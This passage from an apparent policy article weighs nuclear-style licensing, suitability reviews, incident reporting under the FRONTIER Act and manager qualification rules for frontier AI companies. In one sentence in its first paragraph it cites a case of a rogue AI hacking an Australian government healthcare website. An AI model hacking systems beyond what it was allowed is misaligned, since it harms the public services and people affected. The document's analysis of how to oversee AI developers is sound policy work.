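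A suitability review after a failure examines what one company did, so it does not require an agreed body of knowledge about AI. The Hugging Face breach could have justified such a review, and Bhardwaj cites another incident, in which a rogue AI hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. Reviewers could use developers' logs and messages to establish who knew about a problem and when, much as the Japanese regulator used TEPCO's records in 2023.

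The reviewer would need the power to hold back the company's next model in the meantime. Three Mile Island's Unit 1 and TEPCO's plant stayed shut for years. An AI model would be obsolete after that long, so a law would have to set a deadline of weeks or months. The FRONTIER Act would supply part of what is missing by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

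### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can show what will not work, in reply to critics who often say the two are too different to compare. The critics' main reasons, as Hatz lists them, are that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology develops quickly and unpredictably. The ten-year experience rule is a good example of a nuclear requirement that will not work for AI developers.

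*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that a finished model is intangible but points out that training one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy, perhaps 5 gigawatts for a single run by 2030, which is roughly the output of five large reactors. This weakens the objection that software is intangible. The objection matters even less for rules about managers, since a director is as easy to identify at an AI company as at a nuclear one.

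A more relevant difference is that nuclear companies mostly operate finished plants, while AI companies keep developing new models. This is a strong argument against copying the operator's examination. It is a weaker argument against the British arrangements, which also cover design changes and new safety cases. AI companies also operate their models, and someone has to be on duty when something goes wrong.

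The hazards of AI are also less well understood. Engineers know how a reactor core melts, but researchers cannot yet reliably predict what a more capable model will do. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews would still require developers to show that risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear licensees must. That will be difficult while the measurements are so poor. Poor measurements also make competent managers more important, because managers have to decide without a calculated limit.

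Qualification rules could also protect the companies that are already ahead. RAND, a research organisation that studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, warned that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms. Minimum experience requirements would probably do the most harm, because only the few companies that have trained frontier models could supply qualified people. Having each company prove that its staff are competent is fairer to newcomers, since a firm with thirty employees has fewer roles to analyse and can hire from other industries. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does from its verification requirement, but an exemption based only on size would also cover a small company with a dangerous model. ONR's allowance for small nuclear sites avoids this problem by also requiring the risk to be low.
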